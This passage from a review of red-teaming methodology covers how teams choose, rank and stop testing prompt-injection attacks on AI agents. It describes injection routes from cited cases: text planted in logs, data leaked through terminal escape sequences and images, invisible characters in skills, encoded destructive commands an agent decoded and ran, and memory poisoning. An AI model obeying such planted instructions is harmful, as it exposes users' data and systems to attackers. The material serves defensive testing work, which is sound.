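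The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides its attacks. All six of PIAtlas's classes might appear many times in the 200 successes, which would give an estimate of 0%. If the team counted the same successes by sub-technique and 20 sub-techniques appeared only once, the estimate would be 10%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses data from wearable sensors and hospitals to estimate how much of a system's future use will involve situations with too little data. Merging situations likewise makes this share look smaller. A red team should therefore state which level of its taxonomy it used along with the estimate.

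The formula requires each attack to belong to one kind, so attacks that combine techniques need an extra rule. The team can count each combination as its own kind, but the estimate is then about new combinations, which may contain only familiar techniques.

Undiscovered attacks can be harmful even when the estimate is low. The missing 3% could include the email that copies itself across the company, so the team should still complete the minimum testing it set for unacceptable losses.

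### Choosing among sources of discoveries

Teams often have several sources of attacks, such as an automated program, human testers and a bug bounty. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2011) uses the Good-Turing estimate to choose among such sources. The original problem came from electricity grids, where operators may have only minutes to search more than 100,000 possible faults for the few dangerous ones. Several computer models can suggest faults to simulate, and finding the same dangerous fault twice is useless.

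Their rule, Good-UCB, gives each source the score

Uᵢ / nᵢ + c√(ln t / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tries from source i, t is the current step and c sets the size of the exploration bonus. Uᵢ is the number of useful items found by source i that have appeared only once across all sources. The first term is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next try from source i will find something new. The second is the usual UCB bonus for sources with few tries. The rule is to try the source with the highest score, observe the result and recalculate the scores.

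The table gives an invented example after 300 tries on the email assistant.

| Source | Tries | Successes | Weaknesses seen only once | Chance of a new weakness | Score with c = 0.1 | Score with c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a strong seed | 150 | 60 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| Taxonomy sweep | 100 | 15 | 6 | 6.0% | 0.084 | 0.132 |
| Human testers | 50 | 10 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.074 | 0.141 |

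A team that looked only at success rates would keep rewriting the seed, which works 40% of the time. Good-UCB ranks that source last because its successes keep exposing the same weaknesses. It ranks the sweep first with the smaller bonus, but with the larger one it favors the human testers, who have had the fewest tries. The score leaves out cost, so the team has to consider that too. If a try by a human tester costs 20 times as much as an automated one, the sweep is the better choice in both cases.

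Bubeck and colleagues proved that, when the number of items is very large, Good-UCB finds useful items as quickly as an ideal rule that knows how many each source has left. The proof assumes that the sources share no useful items, that each has the same total number of items, and that each draws its items with equal probability. Their experiments suggest that Good-UCB also works well when these three assumptions fail, though each source still draws independently from a distribution that never changes.

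### Why adaptive searches break the estimate

Most red-teaming programs violate that assumption, because they choose each attempt in light of earlier ones. The resulting error can go in either direction.

A search that reworks its successes will produce many similar attacks and few techniques that appear only once. AutoPI's seed version found no new techniques after the 100th attempt per scenario. A team that watched only for new discoveries could have stopped there with 20 techniques and missed at least 12 others that worked against the same model. The lack of new discoveries showed that this search had little left to find, but it gave almost no information about what a different search would find.

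A search that avoids repetition has the opposite problem. Suppose a program tries 34 techniques, moving on from each one once it works, and succeeds with 31. Each of the 31 has succeeded exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 31 / 31 = 100%, even though at most three techniques on the list remain to be found.

A team can get a more meaningful Good-Turing estimate by setting aside part of its budget, perhaps one test in five, for attacks drawn at random from a fixed library, regardless of earlier results. It calculates the estimate from these tests alone, and the other tests can remain adaptive. The estimate still covers only techniques in the library, because no others can be drawn.

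Real attackers also change their methods. They may copy a newly published technique or abandon one that a filter has started to catch, so the next successful attack may not come from the distribution that the team sampled. Developers change the target too. In the competition that Horal and colleagues entered, their success rate fell from 34.93% in the second tournament to 12.29% in the third, after the defending teams strengthened their models.

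### Deciding when to stop

A single stopping rule would be unreliable, so a team can set several conditions before it starts. It might require that every feasible class has had its minimum number of attempts, and that the cost of finding another weakness, as estimated from the random tests, exceeds what the company is willing to pay. It can also require a final batch of tests from a new source, such as a different attack program or a new human tester. If the team finds several new weaknesses in that batch, its earlier searches were too narrow and it should continue testing.

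The team can stop testing one route earlier than the others. Once an attack has worked often enough for developers to reproduce the problem, the remaining attempts are more useful elsewhere until there is a fix to test. A long series of failures is a weaker reason to stop, especially if the attempts were all similar. ASPIRE's records of where each test stalled can help the team interpret those failures. If an approval step stopped every attempt, the team can test that step directly. If the agent never read the hostile text, the team can't tell from the failures whether it would have obeyed.

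If the team runs out of money or time before it meets its conditions for stopping, it should say so in its report and list the classes that fell short of their minimum. Readers could otherwise take the end of testing as a sign that the team had found nearly everything.

A change to the model, harness or defences should restart at least part of the testing. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* reset its live results for every combination of model and defence, and its LlamaGuard test shows how misleading an old ranking can be. A team that wants to keep its old results can convert them into past success rates with a low prior strength, so that a few new results can change the ranking.

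## How a selected subset misses techniques that matter

A red team can overestimate an agent's safety even if it ranks its attacks carefully, adapts to its results and meets every stopping condition. Leaving out attacks can only make a worst-case result look better, because an untested attack can't lower the agent's score. The size of the error depends on which attacks the team missed and how hard it tried the others.

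### The worst-case inequality

Damianakis and Psounis write this bias as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best available attacker who uses only attack class c. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that the team tests, then

min{R(c) : c ∈ S} ≥ min{R(c) : c ∈ C}

The left side is the worst result the team can find, and the right side is the agent's true worst case. Every class in S is also in C, so the lowest value in C can't be higher than the lowest value in S. The two sides are equal only if S contains a class with the lowest value in C.

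The inequality assumes the best available attacker, which few teams have. In the invented example below, a team with a less skilled attacker tests three of four attack classes on the email assistant.

| Class | Survival against the best attacker | Survival in the team's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 80% | 90% |
| Instruction manipulation | 92% | 95% |
| Output coercion | 95% | 97% |
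| Structural spoofing | 55% | Not tested |

The team reports a worst case of 90%, but the true figure is 55%. A better attacker would have brought social engineering down to 80%, so 10 points of the error come from weak attempts. The remaining 25 points come from leaving out structural spoofing. More attempts at the three classes the team chose can't bring the reported worst case below 80%.

Real attackers can also switch between classes. Suppose social engineering breaks 20 of 100 scenarios and structural spoofing breaks a different 20. The agent survives each class in 80% of scenarios, but it survives an attacker who uses both in only 60%. A team that looks only at the lowest R(c) can therefore overstate robustness even if it tests every class perfectly. Damianakis and Psounis present this minimum as an illustration, but in practice they report successful coverage.

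Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60% of scenarios against a general attacker but only 36% against one restricted to a form of structural spoofing, which suggests that the error can be large. Damianakis and Psounis cite these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) to show how much a test can miss by omitting a technique. But the general attacker could have used that technique too, so the figures are better evidence of how much a test can miss when its attempts are weak. A perfect general attacker would do at least as well as the restricted one, so the model's survival rate against it would be at most 36%. If both attackers had the same number of attempts, then in at least 24% of all scenarios the general one failed to break the model when it could have.

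### Five kinds of miss

A team can miss a technique at any stage of selecting attacks, or after testing ends. The table shows how each kind of miss might happen with the email assistant.

| Kind of miss | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent from the taxonomy | No entry covers text planted in server logs, which the assistant reads when an employee asks why a message bounced |
| Wrongly ruled out | The team removes attacks through saved notes because only the assistant can write them, although an email can persuade it to do so |
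| Ranked too low | Encoded text is rare in public test sets, so the team runs out of time before testing it |
| Tried too weakly | The team sends one fake system notice, in a format that the company's mail system never uses |
| Made relevant by a later change | A month after the tests, developers connect the assistant to a shared drive that contractors can edit |

In the first three examples, the attack never enters S. When testers include an attack in S but attempt it weakly, they give it too high a survival rate. If the agent changes after testing, the measured R(c) no longer describes the product in use.

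Public incidents illustrate how such misses could happen, but they rarely show what a company's red team had considered. The company may have known about the weakness and either accepted the risk or been working on a fix. The incidents below are therefore not evidence that any company's testers overlooked a technique.

### Absent from the taxonomy

The security company Tenable found a prompt-injection flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for Google Cloud. Attackers could plant text in logs that the assistant would read, which might have let them compromise a customer's cloud resources. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes this use of logs as a new class of attack.

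Whether the log attack is new depends on the taxonomy. PIAtlas would treat the log as a new delivery route, so a team using PIAtlas with a list of routes would miss the attack only if the list left out logs. Chang and colleagues say the nine-dimension taxonomy might need further dimensions for an attack's medium (text, image or audio) and for attacks that spread between agents. Without a dimension for medium, a team could test all 512 of the taxonomy's configurations without testing a spoken instruction.

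A taxonomy can also name a technique without giving the team anything to run. The published PIAtlas listing had no sub-techniques under "non-semantic sequence", which covers apparently meaningless text. AutoPI writes one injection for each sub-technique, so it would have skipped this technique. Damianakis and Psounis added a sub-technique, the 132nd, to prevent that. AutoPI still only imitates the look of such text, and does not run the optimisation programs that attackers use to find strings that work.

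### Wrongly ruled out

A team might rule out data theft because none of the agent's tools can send data, and forget that data can also leave through an image the agent displays. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers steal data without the victim clicking on anything. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google guards against flaws like EchoLeak by not letting Gemini display images from outside addresses.

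Chang and colleagues describe a less obvious way to leak data. An attacker put an instruction in a spreadsheet cell, and a user then asked a command-line assistant about one customer in the spreadsheet. The instruction made the model collect data from other rows and write it as an escape sequence, a string of characters that controls a terminal. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted the sequence and looked up an internet address containing the data. The model never called a network tool, so a list of its tools would not have revealed the leak. A team that plants a made-up secret to look for leaks should monitor network traffic as well as tool calls.

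A team that tested only untrusted sources would also miss attacks that come through trusted ones. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, an attacker took a legitimate skill (a package of instructions that an agent can load) from a collection curated by OpenAI and added invisible characters that directed Claude to run a command. The user trusted the skill and could not see the added text during an ordinary inspection.

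### Ranked too low

Public test sets are a poor guide to what attackers try. Damianakis and Psounis found that contestants in LLMail-Inject, who faced working defences, used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than these techniques appear in curated test sets. A team that wanted to imitate those contestants would rank all three techniques too low if it went by their frequency in the test sets.

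This comparison comes from one competition with its own rules and defences. It is better evidence of what people attempt than of what works, since most submissions failed. It still seems a better guide to the attacks people are likely to try on an email assistant than templates that researchers wrote in advance.

The order of testing can also make a technique look rarer than it is. Fewer than 4% of AutoPI's successful injections against Qwen3.6-35B used obfuscation, compared with 74% for the rival program PIMiner. Damianakis and Psounis call AutoPI's figure conservative because its sweep tests obfuscation late. Yet AutoPI succeeded with six of the eight obfuscation techniques, while PIMiner and the other two rivals each succeeded with three. If the team had stopped the sweep early, it could have concluded that obfuscation hardly worked against this model.

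Rankings based on frequency also go out of date. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. Google measured a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. A team that ranked web pages low in the autumn might have had reason to rank them higher by spring.

### Tried too weakly

AutoPI also shows that a technique can look ineffective because one program uses it badly. Its full version failed with three techniques against Qwen3.6-35B (fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal), but at least one rival program succeeded with each of them. Together, the programs succeeded with all 34 techniques. A team with only AutoPI's results might have wrongly concluded that the model resisted three of them.

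The same request can also succeed or fail depending on its form. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Claude's computer-use tool in which the user asked Claude to follow setup instructions in a document. Claude rejected a destructive command in plain text, but carried it out when the attacker encoded it and told Claude to decode it first. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, changing the form of one data-leak attack raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%.

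Fixed tests are particularly weak against defences that developers have already tuned to resist them. Nasr and colleagues, whose work Damianakis and Psounis summarise, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but once the attacker could adapt, the rates rose above 90% for most of them. In another study, attackers with access to the model's internals raised the success rate above 50% against all eight agent defences tested.

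SecurityWeek reports that in tests of defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks increased the success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Adapting did not help in the other eight, possibly because the original attack was already strong or the defence blocked every variation the attacker tried.

Replaying old successes has the same limitation as a fixed test. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that worked on the undefended Qwen model and ran each one once, unchanged, against three defences. In the 351 scenarios that all three supported, the injections succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. AutoPI could not adapt to the defences, so Damianakis and Psounis treat these rates as lower bounds on the defences' actual failure rates.

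### Made relevant by a later change

In one attack, a document about Albert Einstein poisoned Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. This attack works only on an assistant that saves information between conversations, so a red team would be right to leave it out when testing an assistant with no memory. If developers later add memory, the old tests provide no evidence about this attack, even if the model and the documents it reads haven't changed.

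Training can also create a weakness even when the tools stay the same. Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and found that early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. Damianakis and Psounis cite this as an example of a gap in training becoming a weakness in the model. A team that repeated only its tool-result tests could have seen an improvement and missed the new weakness.

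Users can change an agent too. An employee who installs a skill or connects another account may add a source of instructions that did not exist when the team wrote its risk profile.

### Forty cases and forty variants

Chang and colleagues tested how much a narrow set of attacks can miss. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace part, which covers office work, with a randomly chosen attack. GPT-5.6 Terra then wrote a variant of each case with three properties that are less common in benchmarks. The injected instruction applied only if a condition was met, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work without changing which actions it took.

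The generator produced an acceptable variant on the first attempt for 35 cases and within three attempts for the other five. Chang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone and with four defences. They also tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, original cases | Attacks that succeeded, generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, no added defence | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
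| Luna with CaMeL | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Luna with MELON | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Luna with a DeBERTa detector | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Luna with PromptArmor | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The original cases made all six configurations look equally safe. The generated cases revealed failures in every configuration and suggested that some defences work better than others. MELON appears to have given no protection, possibly because it compares the agent's behaviour on the user's real task with its behaviour when that task is hidden. An instruction that depends on the user's request may stay inactive when the task is hidden, so the comparison has less to detect.

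In the generated cases, the agent completed 90% of user tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. A company that looked only at attack success would choose CaMeL, even though the agent failed to complete most user tasks with it.

There are reasons not to read too much into the contrast. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because no attack succeeded against it on the original cases, so its rate could only stay the same or rise. With 40 cases, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and 7 successes with a rate of about 9% to 32%. Each variant also changed three properties at once, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference. Changing an answer may, for example, be easier than making the agent take an extra action. The experiment does show that the zero success rate on the original cases did not carry over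 to these variants.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Missed techniques can also weaken a defence that developers build from a red team's attacks. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a red-teaming program that succeeds more often produces better training data. They ran two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDyn. Both programs use reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model when an injection works.

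Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on each collection, then attacked them on 40 pairs from AgentDojo with one fixed attack and two adaptive ones that they had not used in training. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised fine-tuning, a second training method which teaches the model to copy correct actions. The table shows the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks.

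| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. The first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11, but the others are only one or two tasks out of 40. The two Llama collections were also almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of size. The results show that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't always give a better defence, but not that larger collections are usually worse.

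He and colleagues suspect that PISmith kept reusing a few strategies on new tasks. To check, they used a language model to describe the strategies in each injection, then condensed these descriptions into a short dictionary. They then scored how well the dictionary explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate collection that imitates the formatting of chat messages. The score runs from 0 to 1 and should rise as a program finds more of the strategies that the unseen attacks use. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds.

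PIPETTE, the paper's own program, rewards a successful injection more when the existing dictionary explains it poorly, so rewording an old trick earns almost no bonus. Its score on the same attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against models trained with the full PIPETTE system. The full system also changes the training method, so those rates don't isolate the benefit of more varied attacks.

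### Reserving tests for low-ranked attacks

The simplest protection against a bad ranking is to set aside some tests for low-ranked attacks. How much this helps depends on how many of those attacks work. Suppose a team has ranked 40 sub-techniques too low to test, and one of them works on 20% of tries. One try of a sub-technique picked at random from the 40 has a 0.5% chance of exposing it.

| Random tests | Chance of a success if 1 of the 40 works | Chance of a success if 10 of the 40 work |
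|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |
| 300 | 78% | Almost 100% |

A modest reserve of tests is therefore good for detecting a ranking that is broadly wrong, but it will often miss a single important technique. If any reserved test succeeds, the team should investigate that technique and similar ones, not just count the success.

In AutoPI, adding the taxonomy sweep to the seed version raised the number of working techniques from 20 to 32. This result supports testing low-ranked techniques, but it doesn't show how small the reserve can be, because a full sweep is much larger than a reserve of one test in five.

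### Hiding a class from the selection

A team can also test its selection method by hiding a class of attack it already knows. For the email assistant, the team could remove every fake system notice from the library, along with the class's taxonomy entry and past results. A colleague who doesn't know what is missing then selects and runs the tests as usual. If no successful attack uses a fake notice or exposes the same weakness, the method would probably have missed this class if it had been new. The team can repeat this for each class that has worked before.

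The dictionary test by He and colleagues is close to this idea. It checks whether the strategies a program found can explain a family of attacks that the program never received. The two existing programs did poorly and PIPETTE did better, so the test can distinguish between search methods. However, it measures how similar the strategies are, not whether the program would have broken the same scenarios.

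Damianakis and Psounis report a comparison that depends on hidden scenarios instead of hidden classes. Of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, PIMiner broke 16 and the full version of AutoPI broke 14. But PIMiner had built its attack library on 20 of those scenarios, and on the other 21 it broke 9 while AutoPI broke 10. The numbers are too small to say which program is better, but PIMiner's overall lead came entirely from the scenarios it had already seen.

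When a team tests its selection by hiding some attack classes, a failure is more informative than a pass, because the hidden classes are already known. The language model that writes the attacks may reproduce a hidden technique from its training data, which would make the selection look better than it is. An attack that nobody has thought of yet may also differ more from the library than any class the team can hide.

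### Outside testers

Outside testers may use techniques that the company's own team would not consider. Google (2025) combines manual and automated red teams with live hacking events and a programme that pays outside researchers for reports. Tenable found three sets of vulnerabilities in Gemini products, which shows that outsiders can find flaws even when the developer also tests extensively. Tenable's findings don't show how many flaws Google's own teams had already found and fixed.

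Outside testers also have biases. *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that comparisons across models need caution because Gray Swan trained its injection attacker against Claude models. The attacker may exploit Claude's weaknesses better than those of another target. Gray Swan also gave each of its 85 recorded tasks an attack goal that the agent could accomplish in a single turn. Single-turn goals make success easier to score but leave out attacks that plant a note in one session and use it in another.

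Different companies may also use testers or tests with the same gaps. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use IPI Arena in their reports, according to Damianakis and Psounis. A common benchmark makes results easier to compare, but any technique it omits is missing from all three companies' scores on it. For the email assistant, an outside tester who receives the risk profile but not the list of selected attacks is more likely to find something new than one who receives both.

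### Retesting after a change

Gavish (2026) argues in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve injection permanently, because agents keep gaining automation and reading more kinds of content. SecurityWeek reports that Google has also used continuous automated red-teaming to train and test Gemini 2.5.

A smaller team can tie its retests to specific changes. When developers connect a shared drive, for example, the team can search its written assumptions for every attack it ruled out because the assistant read only email. It should also rerun some tests that seem unrelated, since repeating only the tool-result tests would not have caught the weakness Anthropic's training created.

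Rerunning the old selection of attacks after a change only shows whether the agent has become worse at resisting them. The team also has to work out which new attack routes and techniques the change has made possible. For example, adding memory calls for tests that continue over several sessions, which repeated single-session tests cannot replace.

### Publishing what was not tested

Chang and colleagues ask benchmark designers to publish the categories and combinations they test, what they deliberately leave out, and any properties they could not determine. They want developers of defences to distinguish the attacks they evaluated from those they claim to stop. Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting results for each class alongside the overall success rate.

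For the email assistant, the team might report that it made at least 20 attempts in five of the six PIAtlas classes. It could add that it tried only two encodings, excluded images because the harness passes only text to the model, and ran no attack that spanned more than three sessions. A customer who plans to let the assistant read scanned invoices would then know the results don't cover that use.

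Publishing the classes of attack a team left out mainly helps readers compare the tests with their own deployment, and it lets outside testers start with what the team didn't test. It doesn't find any weaknesses itself. A detailed list could also help attackers, so the team can keep specific attacks confidential, as MLCommons does with its jailbreaks.

### What breadth costs

This extra testing takes attempts away from the attacks the team considers most promising. That is a serious objection, because the Gemini result itself shows that concentrating on one technique can break scenarios that a general search fails to break.

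Suppose a team can run 1,000 tests and has a list of 100 attack techniques, eight of which work. It can try every technique ten times, or try its ten highest-ranked techniques 100 times each. If a working technique succeeds on 5% of tries, ten tries have a 40% chance of revealing it and 100 tries have a 99% chance. Trying every technique finds about 3.2 of the eight working techniques on average. Trying just the top ten finds more only if they include at least four that work.

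If each working technique succeeds on only 1% of tries, the broad plan finds fewer than one working technique on average. The narrow plan does better if just two of its top ten techniques work. Broad testing is therefore at the greatest disadvantage against a strong agent, because each technique needs many tries before it works once.

The team can reduce the testing needed by trying many techniques first, then giving more attempts to those that nearly work, such as those that make the agent search for private data but not send it. How to divide the budget between these two stages remains uncertain, and Damianakis and Psounis leave the best search strategy for a given target and objective to future work. A team that needs a defensible estimate of the worst case will need a large budget for both.
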